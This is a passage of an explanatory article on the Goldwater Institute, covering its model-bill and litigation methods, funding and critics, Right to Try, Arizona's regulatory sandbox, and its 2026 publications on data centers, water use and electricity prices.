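# The Goldwater Institute and libertarian positions on state AI regulation

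## The institute: its history, methods, money and critics

The Goldwater Institute is a conservative and libertarian think tank in Phoenix, Arizona, that drafts legislation for state lawmakers across the United States and sues governments over constitutional rights. Conservative activists founded it in 1988 with the blessing of Barry Goldwater, the Arizona senator and 1964 Republican presidential nominee. It works on school choice, health care, free speech, property rights and occupational licensing. It is also one of several allied free-market groups in the debate over state laws written specifically to govern AI. Its own publications on AI deal mostly with data centers and the technology's benefits, and its allies make much of the explicit case against state regulation.

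The institute mainly published research for its first two decades. In June 2007 it opened the Scharf-Norton Center for Constitutional Litigation and hired Clint Bolick to run it. Bolick had co-founded the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents small businesses against regulators. Darcy Olsen, who had joined in 2001, led the institute through this expansion. Bolick left in 2016 to join the Arizona Supreme Court, and Olsen stepped down the next year. Victor Riches, already president, then became chief executive, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Riches still holds both posts. He came from the staff of Governor Doug Ducey, where he developed a law to protect the "sharing economy", according to his official biography, the Goldwater Institute's *Victor Riches*.

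### From a policy paper to a statute

The institute's main tool is the model bill, draft legislation that an outside group writes for lawmakers in any state to introduce. The process usually starts with a policy paper that describes a problem and proposes a change in the law. Staff draft the change as a bill, and a sympathetic legislator sponsors it in one state, often Arizona. Staff then testify for the bill, send out fact sheets and answer objections. Once one state has passed it, lawmakers elsewhere can introduce nearly the same text and cite the first state as a precedent. Meanwhile, the institute files lawsuits against the practices that the bill would end.

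The Goldwater Institute's campaign against union "release time", the practice of paying public employees while they do union work, combined research, litigation and, reportedly, bill drafting. *A Reporter's Guide to the Goldwater Institute*, a hostile but detailed 2013 report from the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, traces the sequence. The institute published a report on release time in 2011, then went to court and circulated a fact sheet in 2012. In 2013, after a court had ruled in the institute's favor, a local blog reported that it had drafted an Arizona bill on the subject. The center also collected emails that legislators had released under open-records law. In one, the institute's Nick Dranias told the speaker of the Arizona House that a different bill was "a very high priority for us" and worried about which committee would get it.

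The institute's method has the most effect when other states copy its measures. Bolick drafted a guarantee of secret ballots in union elections, and four states (Utah, Arizona, South Dakota and South Carolina) approved it at the polls in November 2010. Right to Try, the institute's best-known bill, opens a path to unapproved drugs for patients with life-threatening illness. It became law in 41 states before Congress passed a federal version. The Goldwater Institute (2025) gives that count in its tax return for 2024, where it also lists 41 active lawsuits and 50 "victories", a figure that combines statutes and court wins. In the same return it describes "litigation by letterhead", in which a lawyer's letter persuades an agency to back down before anyone sues. For 2025 the Goldwater Institute (2025) claimed credit for nearly 50 enacted laws. These are the institute's own counts, and they measure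 activity better than influence because a bill that passes usually has several groups behind it.

In 2025, the Goldwater Institute's litigation expenses exceeded its legislative expenses only if donated work is counted. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) list $4.85 million for litigation and $3.18 million for legislative work. The litigation figure includes an estimated $2.77 million in legal and research work donated by outsiders. Without that donated work, legislative expenses were higher by more than $1 million.

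The American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, is one of two national organizations that help spread the institute's bills to other states. It brings state legislators together with private members, such as companies and think tanks, on joint task forces where each group votes on proposed model bills. When the institute brought a package against the Common Core school standards to the education task force, the legislators approved it 14 to 6 and the private members 9 to 4, according to meeting notes that the Center for Media and Democracy cites. ALEC's bylaws make its state leaders responsible for getting its bills introduced in their own states.

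ALEC membership gives a think tank a vote and access to legislators who might sponsor its bills. In late 2012 the institute's education director presented a bill to the task force that would have mailed every household a guide to private schools and home schooling. Within months Representative Debbie Lesko, ALEC's Arizona co-chair, was sponsoring a nearly identical bill. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Donors Trust, a conservative grant-making fund, gave ten state think tanks, including Goldwater, a total of $200,000 to attend ALEC meetings in 2011.

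The institute belongs to the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks that work at state level. Membership brings contacts, publicity and occasionally a little money, such as the $31,549 the network gave the institute in 2007 and 2008. A 2026 network bulletin of short notices from member groups reported that the Idaho Freedom Foundation and Goldwater had jointly demanded an investigation of public universities under a state law on diversity courses.

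Accounts differ on how closely the network's members coordinate. Its head, Tracie Sharp, told Type Investigations (2013) that the network was loosely connected and had no coordinated agenda, but the reporters thought its members were working from a similar script. The Center for Media and Democracy (2013) counted the network and many of its affiliates among ALEC's most active members and largest sponsors. Both descriptions could be accurate, since groups that share donors and sit on the same task forces can push the same bills without central direction.

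### The CityNorth lawsuit and the "presumption of liberty"

The institute's lawyers pick cases that might set broad precedents. *Turken v. Gordon*, one of the litigation center's first cases, changed the law for the whole state but left in place the deal they were challenging.

The deal concerned CityNorth, a planned complex of shops, offices, hotels and homes in Phoenix. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's opinion in *Turken v. Gordon* (2010), the developer promised to set aside 2,980 garage spaces for the public and 200 for commuters for 45 years. In return, the city would pay it a sum equal to half of certain taxes from the site, up to $97.4 million over about eleven years. In August 2007 the institute sued on behalf of Meyer Turken and other local taxpayers and business owners. They relied on the Gift Clause of the Arizona constitution, which forbids governments to make a donation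 or grant to a private company "by subsidy or otherwise".

The trial judge sided with the city, counting the extra tax revenue from the shops as part of what Phoenix was getting for its money. The state Court of Appeals largely overturned the deal in December 2008, according to Snell & Wilmer's note to clients, *Turken v. Gordon* (2009). The state Supreme Court took the case and ruled in January 2010.

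Its test requires that the payment serve a public purpose and that what the government pays not be grossly out of proportion to what it receives. The justices deferred to the city council on whether the payment served a public purpose, and they accepted that indirect benefits such as jobs and tax revenue could count. But in judging proportion, they counted only what the developer had promised to provide, at its market value. Vice Chief Justice Andrew Hurwitz gave the example of a broken sewer line that several contractors would repair for $5,000. A city could not pay one of them $5 million on the ground that the repair would prevent an epidemic. The CityNorth agreement "quite likely" violated the constitution by this standard. But the court's earlier opinions could have misled the city, so the justices applied the clarified rule only to future deals.

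In the Goldwater Institute's *Arizona Supreme Court Strikes Down Future Taxpayer Subsidies* (2014), a release from the day of the ruling that its website now misdates, Bolick announced that the days of "rampant corporate welfare" in Arizona were ending. The case went back to the Court of Appeals on other constitutional claims, but the property crash made the payments unlikely. By October 2011 the site had 175,000 square feet of shops, and payments required at least a million. David Krietor, a deputy city manager, expected the agreement never to take effect, according to the blog Mortgage and Real Estate News (2011). CommercialSearch's *Summit Condos Trade Up; City Looks to End CityNorth Development Contract* reported that the city was trying to revoke the agreement. The ruling remained a precedent, and the Arizona Supreme Court cited *Turken* and used the two-part test again in *Darcie Schires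 v. Cathy Carlat*, a Gift Clause case from 2021.

CityNorth was a fight over public money, but other Goldwater Institute campaigns concern whether people need the government's permission to act. In its appeals to donors, the institute describes its aim as restoring a "presumption of liberty", under which "people are free to act without first asking permission from the government". The nearest idea in technology policy is permissionless innovation, the view that the law should allow new products by default and deal with harms afterwards. The alternative is the system for approving new drugs, where a firm must satisfy a regulator before it sells a product. The presumption of liberty is a claim about what individuals have a right to do, though, while permissionless innovation is about how a society should handle a technology whose effects nobody can yet predict.

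It also matters which level of government requires permission, because a higher government's law can override a lower one's. This is called preemption, and it can help or hurt a group that works state by state. A state legislature can use it to stop cities from banning something, but Congress can use it to override a policy that the group spent years getting through state legislatures.

### Money and donors

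The institute took in $13,182,011 in 2025, spent $11,111,235 and ended the year with assets of $46,348,923, according to its audited accounts. The latest tax return on ProPublica's page *Barry Goldwater Institute For Public Policy Research* is for 2024 and lists revenue of $12,677,478, expenses of $8,162,349 and assets of $44,169,498. The audited expenses for 2024 are higher by $2,513,500, the value of that year's donated services, which the tax form leaves out.

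More than half of the Goldwater Institute's assets come from one couple, Logan and Barbara Van Sittert. They paid for a center for constitutional advocacy in 2023, when the institute's revenue reached $31.7 million, and the fund in their name held $24.5 million at the end of 2025. Another donor, who is anonymous, provided about 90 percent of the donated legal and research services in 2025. Those services were worth roughly $2.5 million, nearly a fifth of the year's revenue. A contribution of that size is hard to reconcile with the statement in the institute's *Financials and Reports* that its work is "not reliant on any single source of income".

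Federal tax law does not oblige the institute to publish its donors' names, so outsiders work backward from the filings of foundations that gave. The Center for Media and Democracy compiled a partial list in 2013. Its larger and better-known entries include these:

| Donor | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Donors Capital Fund | $1,597,462 | 2008–2010 |
| Jaquelin Hume Foundation | $414,971 | 1999, 2001–2010 |
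| Thomas Roe's foundation | $277,500 | 1998–2001, 2003–2006, 2009–2011 |
| Walton Family Foundation | $205,000 | 1998, 2000, 2010 |
| Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation | $140,000 | 2006–2010 |
| Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation | $75,000 | 2004–2006 |

(The center's year-by-year figures for Donors Capital Fund add up to $10,000 less than its total.) In 2018, PBS NewsHour also reported ties to the Koch family and the Walton foundation. The direct Koch money on the list is small. It is unclear whether the first row includes more, because Donors Capital Fund passes on money from wealthy clients without revealing whose it is. A foundation run by Charles Koch gave almost $8 million to the fund's affiliate, Donors Trust, between 2005 and 2011, and the Center for Public Integrity could not establish where that money ended up.

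No technology company appears on the list, and the 2025 accounts show no restricted fund labeled for AI or technology, though they do show funds for healthcare, banking and "critical race theory & academic transparency". This is weak evidence that no technology company funds the institute, and the public records cannot settle the question. The list stops in 2011, the institute does not disclose whether it has direct corporate donors, and a company could give through an intermediary or without restrictions.

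### The watchdogs' case and the institute's answer

The center published its guide jointly with Arizona Working Families, a group backed by the AFL-CIO labor federation. The institute's bills often targeted unions, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. The guide mainly accuses the institute of working with ALEC to change state law for the benefit of big business while presenting itself as a charity funded by individuals. It quotes Barry Goldwater's widow, Susan, who said that her husband disliked "seeing it turn into a special-interest, big-business lobbying group".

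Lucy Caldwell, then the institute's spokeswoman, answered the criticisms point by point in an email interview printed with the Phoenix New Times' *Goldwater Institute “Lends” $1.9 Million to Rich Guy on Its Board*. On Koch and ALEC, she wrote that a conservative organization naturally takes money from, and works with, other conservative organizations. That is fair, but it leaves open who sets the institute's priorities. *Turken* is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the institute is purely a business lobby, because such a lobby would be unlikely to sue to stop a city from subsidizing a developer.

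The headline was about up to $1.9 million that the institute had put into promissory notes from Shamrock, the dairy and food company of its co-founder and board member Norman McClelland. Caldwell called this a prudent way to invest idle cash at above-market interest. The newspaper's writer, Stephen Lemons, replied that calling it an investment did not remove the appearance of a conflict of interest. The 2025 accounts do not show this practice, and government securities make up $38.2 million of the $40.6 million in investments.

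The guide also objects that a group hostile to government spending collected about $1 million in legal fees from Arizona after helping to overturn part of the state's public campaign-finance system in 2011. Caldwell answered that governments that violate people's rights should bear the cost, and that the money pays for later cases. The institute put its lobbying spending at under $18,000 for 2011, and she explained that it reports only the share of each employee's time spent on lobbying. She also complained of "multiple errors" in the guide, which contains at least one. It accuses the institute of raising its two top executives' pay by 185 percent from 2007 to 2011, but the salaries it prints imply a rise of about 85 percent.

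The institute does not apologize for its secrecy. When Senator Dick Durbin asked in 2013 whether it supported ALEC, Olsen replied in a letter carried by the Washington Examiner that she would not say, "not because we disavow ALEC—far from it" but because silence was her right. The institute's lawyers have since turned that position into a constitutional argument. In 2022 Arizona voters passed Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act, with 72 percent in favor. It requires groups that spend more than $50,000 on campaign media over two years to disclose donors who gave more than $5,000 and to trace the money to its original source.

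The Goldwater Institute (2025) called the donor disclosure law a "donor-doxxing law" and challenged it on behalf of two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors. Scott Day Freeman, an attorney at the institute, argued that people who support a cause should not have to risk retaliation or violence for it. In a commentary on the law, the institute wrote, "Privacy is for individuals; transparency is for the government." The law's supporters answer that voters cannot judge a message without knowing who paid for it. The dispute depends largely on whether a donor who funds political advertising is acting as a private individual or as a participant in public power.

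On June 29, 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) upheld the act against the broad challenge and held that donations for campaign media are not private affairs under the state constitution. It let one claim proceed, that disclosure might chill these particular plaintiffs' speech because their donors fear harassment. Bolick, now a justice, joined a partial dissent. The act's defenders declared a win in the Campaign Legal Center's *In a Victory for Voters, Arizona Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 211*, as did the institute's co-counsel in Holtzman Vogel's *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed*. The act covers election-related media, so even in full force it would reveal little about who pays for a model bill or a lawsuit.

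## Right to Try and regulatory sandboxes: the case against asking permission first

Timothy Sandefur, the institute's vice president for litigation, makes its fullest argument against prior approval in his 2016 book *The Permission Society*. The book covers permits of every kind, from building houses to owning guns. Sandefur begins by saying that not having to ask permission is "one of the most essential parts of freedom", according to WORLD's *The out-of-control bureaucratic branch of government*.

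Sandefur contrasts two legal approaches to harm. Under the nuisance system, people may use their property as they like unless they hurt someone, in which case courts can make them pay damages or stop. Under a permit system, nobody may act until an official agrees. The Claremont Review of Books illustrated the difference with restaurants, where a permit system relies on inspections and Sandefur would rely on lawsuits and other market forces. In a summary of the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Sandefur admits that the nuisance system is "basically reactive" and often allows harm to happen before courts act. He still prefers it because he thinks permits do more damage, much of it unseen.

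Part of Sandefur's argument rests on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no government can gather all the information it would need to run an economy. Sandefur once challenged a Kentucky law that required new moving companies to prove that the public needed them and let existing movers object. When he asked an official in a deposition how the state judged need, the official replied, "There are no objective criteria." Sandefur won the case. He also argues that permits reward people with friends in office. He is troubled most by the businesses that never start because their founders looked at the forms and hearings and gave up, a loss no one can measure.

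The case for permissionless innovation in technology rests on the same reasoning. A regulator who must approve a product in advance has to guess at effects that will only become clear once people use it. If the regulator wrongly blocks the product, no one sees the benefits that were lost.

### Counting the victims of delay

The Goldwater Institute's *Everyone Deserves the Right to Try* (2014) distinguishes two mistakes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make: approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous (a type one error) and delaying a drug that works (a type two error). Both can kill, but deaths caused by delay are harder to see. Patients harmed by an approved drug can appear before a congressional committee, while nobody can say which patients a delayed drug would have saved.

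The paper argues that this makes officials too cautious. It quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find "a single instance" of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller, who founded the agency's biotechnology office, recalled a supervisor who balked at a well-supported drug because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Elsewhere the Goldwater Institute blamed a quarter of a million deaths on the five years the FDA took to accept that aspirin helps prevent second heart attacks. That death toll depends on the agency's own estimates.

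The institute concludes that the burden of proof should move from the patient to the state. Christina Sandefur (2017) wrote in *Safeguarding the Right to Try* that the FDA presumes patients should not have a drug until officials certify it as safe and effective. Sandefur, the institute's executive vice president, helped draft the Right to Try bill to reverse that presumption for dying patients.

The evidence about blame is a good reason to expect too much caution, but it does not show how much caution would be right. The institute's own history of drug law includes two disasters that are evidence for caution. In 1937, a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and Congress responded by requiring safety tests before sale. Thalidomide later caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the FDA had kept it off the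 market over safety concerns.

Christina Sandefur answers that both were failures of safety. She objects mainly to the 1962 law that made manufacturers prove a drug is effective as well as safe. Yet by her figures, only about a third of drugs pass the second phase of human trials, and about a quarter pass the third. If those rates apply in sequence, roughly one in twelve drugs that pass first-phase safety testing will pass the next two phases. A dying patient may sensibly take that chance, but most of the drugs on offer will later fail.

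### Right to Try, from Colorado to Congress

The institute's model bill requires the patient to have a terminal disease, to have considered all approved treatments, to have a doctor's recommendation and to give informed consent. The drug must have passed Phase 1, which tests for toxic effects in 20 to 80 volunteers, and must still be in clinical trials. The manufacturer may refuse to provide it for any reason, including short supply or fear of lawsuits, and insurers need not pay for it. State laws based on the bill also shield doctors, as well as manufacturers that act with reasonable care.

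Patients already had another route, which the FDA calls expanded access. A doctor whose patient cannot join a trial can apply to the agency to use the drug anyway. The FDA can refuse if the evidence is too weak or the treatment would interfere with trials. An ethics panel, called an institutional review board, must also agree, and the manufacturer can refuse here too. So Right to Try mainly removes the need for the FDA's permission.

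The institute complained that expanded access was too slow and laborious. The estimated completion time on the application form was 100 hours, although the FDA disputed that reading. In 2012 only 940 patients obtained drugs through expanded access.

Colorado passed the first Right to Try law in 2014. The institute's Darcy Olsen (2016) told a Senate committee that there were 24 such laws by February 2016, and by mid-2017 there were 37. Their effect was unclear because federal law controls the sale of unapproved drugs. A Yale Law Journal essay, *Fighting for the "Right To Try" Unapproved Drugs* (2014), addressed whether they changed the legal position at all.

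Christina Sandefur replied that states may protect individual rights more strongly than the federal constitution does. But in 1979 the Supreme Court refused to exempt dying cancer patients from the drug-approval law so that they could take laetrile, an unproven remedy, and in 2007 a federal appeals court found no constitutional right to unapproved drugs. Sandefur argued that both cases were different because Right to Try covers only drugs that have passed Phase 1 safety testing. That is true of the laetrile case but not the 2007 case, whose plaintiffs, by her own account, were asking for drugs that had passed basic safety testing.

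Her best example of a state law at work came from Texas. The FDA had stopped Ebrahim Delpassand, a Houston oncologist, from giving more patients a cancer drug called LU-177 after its final trial. He used the new state law to treat 78 people, and testified that many who had been given three to six months to live were still alive a year later. The law clearly expanded access, but the case is weaker evidence about survival because there was no comparison group. LU-177 had also finished all three phases of testing, well beyond what the law requires.

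President Trump signed the federal act on May 30, 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018) counts 40 states with laws by then, one fewer than the institute does. It describes one aim as helping patients get drugs without FDA permission and another, which it attributes to the institute and some legislators, as taking government out of the individual's choice altogether. Under the federal act, patients must have exhausted approved options and be unable to join a trial. The drug must be under active study or awaiting an FDA decision, and the agency must not have put its trials on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*.

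The Goldwater Institute has since called for a separate Right to Try for treatments that doctors tailor to one patient's genes. It argues that such treatments cannot go through ordinary trials, so the federal act does not cover them. This is a sensible complaint about a system designed for drugs that many patients take. But a law that covers these treatments cannot require the ordinary Phase 1 trial, the safeguard on which Christina Sandefur had based much of her legal case.

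### Who uses it

Few manufacturers have supplied drugs under the federal act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 through 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, for a total of 21 if no drug appears in more than one period. The FDA doesn't publish the number of patients, so total use is unknown. By comparison, *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (FactCheck.org, 2026) reports that the FDA approved 99 percent of single-patient requests for expanded access in fiscal years 2019 through 2023 (17,806 of 17,964). The White House supplied no evidence for Trump's statement that the law has saved thousands of lives. A spokesman for the institute said that patient privacy laws kept the institute from tracking use.

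Critics conclude that the FDA was never the main obstacle. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies were far more likely than the agency to say no. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University, said large manufacturers avoid Right to Try because a company that needs the FDA to approve its drug has little reason to go around the FDA. The agency can also use confidential results from other trials to make a treatment plan safer. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46 percent had tried to use expanded access and 14 percent had tried Right to Try.

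Klein, Moch and Caplan (2021) went further and accused the institute of designing the law to get around FDA oversight. The institute would be unlikely to deny this. In *"Right to Try" Marks New Era in the Treatment of Terminally Ill Patients*, Lopez Bauman (2018), then the institute's director of healthcare policy, called it "absurd" to put researchers' interest in data above a patient's right to decide. She added that the act kept existing safety protections.

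The institute's stronger reply is that the 99 percent approval rate counts only people who managed to apply. A commentary in The Washington Times (2016) accepted the figure but cited a Goldwater report that most doctors and patients either did not know about expanded access or found it so complex that help came too late. Later events partly support this. In 2016 the FDA introduced a shorter form that it said took 45 minutes. Requests rose from an average of about 1,200 a year in fiscal 2010 through 2015 to about 3,600 a year in 2019 through 2023. The Right to Try campaign may deserve part of the credit, since even Bateman-House thinks it made more people aware that they could ask. But the later years include the pandemic, and the shorter form would have helped without any new law.

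Some libertarian supporters of Right to Try now consider the law a disappointment. Jeffrey Singer, a physician who was a visiting fellow at the institute until 2026, wrote in the Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?* that the record is "far thinner than the rhetoric". A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026) noted that removing the FDA from the process did not resolve manufacturers' reluctance, legal liability or a lack of clinical facilities. These obstacles are serious problems for the institute's account of why patients went without treatment. They matter less to its moral claim, since someone who thinks the state has no right to refuse a dying patient would object even if refusals were rare.

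### One firm's path through Arizona's sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a milder departure from prior approval, because the regulator stays in charge but lets a firm test a product for a limited time without some of the usual licenses. Britain opened one for financial technology in 2016, and Arizona created the first in the United States with HB 2434 in 2018. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jeff Weninger, complained that a young company could spend years and millions of dollars getting through 50 different licensing systems, according to *AG Brnovich Works With Rep. Weninger to Introduce Groundbreaking Regulatory Sandbox*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

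A start-up that has a phone app for sending money but no money-transmitter license can apply to test it in Arizona's regulatory sandbox. It pays $500 and sends the Attorney General a description of the app, its risks, and its plans for running the test and winding it down. The office consults other agencies and decides within 90 days, unless both sides agree to take longer. A firm that is admitted can operate for 24 months. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2434* summary, it may serve up to 10,000 customers, all Arizona residents, who may each send up to $2,500 at a time and $25,000 in total. If the firm can show enough capital and good risk controls, it may serve up to 17,500 customers, who may each send up to $15,000 at a time and $50,000 in total.

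Before serving anyone, the start-up must explain in English and Spanish that the app is a temporary test that the state does not endorse. The start-up remains subject to Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act and to federal law, which may require an anti-money-laundering program, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Arizona Attorney General's Office. At least 30 days before the test ends, the start-up must say whether it will leave or ask for more time. If it leaves, it has 60 days after the test to shut the service down. An extension lasts up to a year, during which the start-up must seek a license and report its progress quarterly.

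HB 2434 still requires applicants to get permission. Timothy Sandefur's remedy for bad permits, which the Goldwater Institute calls "Permit Freedom", requires clear criteria, a firm deadline and an appeal to a real judge. HB 2434 includes a deadline, but the Attorney General has discretion to reject applicants, and neither a denial nor a later removal from the program is an appealable agency action under the act.

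The Arizona Banker (2019) reported that the office had received 15 applications and admitted seven firms by 2019. The first, Omni Mobile, planned to test a payment system at a Tucson resort. These numbers are small but better than those of most American sandboxes. The Pelican Institute's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022) found that only five of 18, including Arizona's, had attracted any participants.

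The Arizona Attorney General's Office presents Verdigris Holdings, which entered the state's fintech sandbox in 2019, as a success. Verdigris became the parent of BrightFi, which provides digital banking for people who cannot afford a traditional bank or do not want one. BrightFi's chief executive said that the sandbox gave the company confidence and "a degree of latitude" to test its approach. That is one participant's opinion, and it is hard to know how the company would have done outside the sandbox. The Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona's fintech sandbox* found no public figure for the program's cost but cited research that sandboxes can cost more than $1 million to run.

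Arizona has expanded its use of sandboxes twice. In 2019 Governor Doug Ducey created a second sandbox for property technology, according to GPEC, the Phoenix area's economic development group. In 2022 the legislature passed HB 2731, which opened the original program to innovations in any industry. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Welcome To Arizona's Regulatory Sandbox* page invited applications in 2026, but HB 2434 set the program to expire on July 1, 2028. In 2024 and 2025 the governor vetoed bills that would have changed the definition of innovation to suit blockchain and digital assets. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2906* attributes the second veto to county treasurers' concerns.

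Credit for these laws goes mainly to the institute's allies and to state officials. The Attorney General's office credits Mark Brnovich, then attorney general, with initiating the 2018 bill and does not mention the Goldwater Institute. The Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes sandboxes across the country, calls Americans for Prosperity Arizona "instrumental" in passing the 2022 law. Sandboxes fit the Goldwater Institute's philosophy, and it may have supported both laws, but showing that it helped shape them would take testimony or a draft bill.

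### Privilege for the firms that get in

Sandboxes can also violate equal treatment, a principle that the institute's own writers value. Knight and Mitchell (2020), in *The Sandbox Paradox*, point out that a sandbox attracts firms only if it relieves them of a real cost. Because the regulator grants that relief firm by firm, the firms it admits can gain a government-made advantage over their rivals. Investors may also see admission as a mark of approval. At least 40 percent of the firms that completed tests in the first British group received investment during or after testing.

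Arizona's rules make this worse by requiring that an applicant's product have no widely available equivalent in the state, as far as the Attorney General knows. A second company with a similar and perhaps better product could therefore be rejected, and an official has to decide what counts as innovative. Knight and Mitchell doubt that regulators are equipped to judge this and warn of favoritism.

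Defenders of sandboxes start by arguing that the existing rules are unfair. Watkins, Daniels and Slayton (2018), in *First in the Nation*, argue that licensing already distorts the market by keeping newcomers out, and that a sandbox can reduce the distortion while officials watch for harm. Empey (2025), of the Libertas Institute, told a Kansas Senate committee that sandboxes serve innovators "both big and small, old and new". Arizona lets licensed companies apply and sets no limit on the number of participants, but applying does not guarantee admission.

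A better answer is to change the sandbox's design. Knight and Mitchell do not claim that the risk of privilege outweighs the benefits, and they describe sandboxes that reduce that risk. Utah counts it in an applicant's favor if a competitor is already taking part. Australia went further and waived the license for every firm that met published conditions, so a company only had to notify the regulator before it began. Of all these arrangements, Australia's comes closest to the presumption of liberty. Libertas also argues that a successful test shows officials which rules to reform or repeal for everyone. If officials regularly did so, the privilege would be temporary.

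### Consent and harm to others

The Sandefurs were writing about medicine and permits, so applying their reasoning to AI takes an extra step. Christina Sandefur likens Right to Try to self-defense and says the drugs "pose no risk of harm to others". The patient who accepts the risk also bears it, but many AI systems can harm people other than the user. A tenant who never agreed to automated screening can lose an apartment because of a program's mistake, and a criminal can use a model to defraud someone who has never used it.

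Timothy Sandefur's principle allows for such cases, since he would presume people free "unless they're going to harm some other person", but it doesn't settle when the state should step in. Lawsuits after the fact work badly when the harm is hard to trace, spread thinly over many people or impossible to undo, so for those harms his admission that the nuisance system is reactive is a serious concession.

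The argument about unseen victims applies more easily to AI. If a regulator held up an AI tool that detected cancer early, the people the tool would have saved would be as hard to identify as those who died waiting for a drug. But Right to Try is an awkward model for skipping advance review, because its drugs must first pass a safety trial under the FDA's rules. A similar law for AI would require developers to pass a safety test before they offered a system even to willing users. Sandbox rules could limit the number of customers and require a warning that they were taking part in a test, but the warning would not reach the tenant or the fraud victim.

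## What the institute says about AI and data centers

The Goldwater Institute collects its writing on AI and data centers on a web page called *The Data Center Future*, which lists five publications, all from 2026. Two defend data centers against local restrictions, two are about electricity, and one describes AI's benefits at work and at home. None focuses on state AI laws, chatbots, AI in medicine or AI and free speech, so readers have to infer the institute's view of AI regulation from what it says about land, power and jobs.

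### The case for building in Arizona

The institute set out its basic position in January in *Data Centers*, in which Springman and Beard (2026) credit Phoenix's rise to second place among the country's data center hubs to affordable land and power, fiber-optic lines, tax incentives and light regulation. They cite a forecast that the area's capacity will grow by 553 percent, to about 5,340 megawatts. They see a threat from cities, which have begun to restrict new projects because of fears about water and electricity that Springman and Beard mostly consider myths. They want the state to streamline zoning and permitting, set clear rules "and then step aside".

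They also argue that a city that refuses data centers only raises costs, because demand for computing stays the same and companies build the centers elsewhere. This argument is stronger against a nationwide refusal than against a single city's. Cloud companies sell to customers across the country, so a family in Mesa would probably pay about the same for online storage if the servers were in Nevada.

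### Water and tax revenue

The Goldwater Institute's *The Data Center Debate*, a question-and-answer guide dated April 13, 2026, gives more numbers but cites fewer sources. It puts data centers' water consumption at less than 0.05 percent of the nation's freshwater withdrawals. This comparison makes their share of water use look smaller, because withdrawals include water that power plants and other users later return to rivers.

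Data centers' share of national water use is also a poor guide to their effect on a desert aquifer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* estimates that a single very large AI data center uses hundreds of thousands of gallons a day. In Pinal County, south of Phoenix, the developer of the La Osa project offered to cap its fresh water use at 600 acre-feet a year, or about 536,000 gallons a day, after shrinking the plan by 80 percent. County supervisors still rejected the project 4 to 1 in August, according to Holland & Hart's *The Land Use Lesson at La Osa Energy Center*. Springman and Beard are right that closed-loop and air-cooled designs need much less water, though air cooling usually takes more electricity.

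The guide's example on taxes is Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers provide about 38 percent of general fund revenue and supposedly pay $26 in taxes for every $1 of public services they use. The institute attributes the first figure to government financial reports but gives no source for the second. Even if the ratio is right, it would not carry over to Arizona, which exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. According to the guide, a major project employs 1,500 to 5,000 construction workers, but each facility accounts for only about 150 direct and indirect jobs once it opens. Murphy's *Mohave County may remove data centers as economic development goal* lists the small number of permanent jobs among the complaints of Phoenix's mayor, Kate Gallego, and others.

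### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

The guide denies that data centers drive up electricity prices. It attributes higher prices to regulation, infrastructure spending and the cost of generating power. Springman and Beard defend the same view by comparing states. New York and California have strict climate policies and expensive electricity, while Virginia has below-average rates and nearly 600 data centers. Their sources on prices are two free-market groups, the Institute for Energy Research and Montana's Frontier Institute.

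The comparison cannot show what Virginians would have paid without the data centers, and it does not cover future bills. Vanderbilt University's *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a projection that rising demand could add as much as $14 to $37 a month to household bills in Virginia by 2040, after inflation.

So far, though, the evidence mostly supports the institute. Sarah Montalbano, writing for Colorado's free-market Independence Institute, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis that found inflation-adjusted retail prices tended to fall in the states where electricity use grew fastest from 2019 to 2025. One likely reason is that a utility with more sales can spread the fixed cost of its grid across them. A Utah Legislature presentation summarizes a 2026 study by Ryu and Hiatt, who found that doubling a utility's data center capacity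 was associated with a 0.65 percent rise in residential prices, or about a dollar on a $150 bill. The effect was concentrated in cooperatives and city-owned utilities. They found no significant effect among investor-owned utilities, which serve 68 percent of Americans.

Ryu and Hiatt found a clearer effect on wholesale prices, which rose by about $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the affected zone in the year after a data center arrived. Regulators change retail rates slowly, so some of that increase may not have reached households yet.

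### Ferraro's argument about prices

*Pricing Scarcity* (Ferraro, 2026), the institute's most substantial paper on the topic, examines the gap between wholesale and retail prices. Domenico Ferraro, an economist at Arizona State University, concedes more than the guide does. He notes that data centers have contributed to sharply rising prices in the auctions that PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic, uses to secure future capacity. He also cites Berkeley Lab's estimate that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and its projection that they will use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The 2023 share is consistent with national sales of nearly 4,000 terawatt-hours and the laboratory's total for data centers, which the Institute for Energy Research gives as 176 terawatt-hours.

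Ferraro starts from the fact that utilities cannot store much electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. In wholesale markets, grid operators call on more expensive plants as demand rises, and the price rises with them. Most homes and businesses instead pay a preset rate that changes only occasionally, so they have no reason to use less when the grid is strained. In Arizona, where the main utilities generate power as well as deliver it, some customers pay more on summer afternoons, but few pay prices that follow actual conditions.

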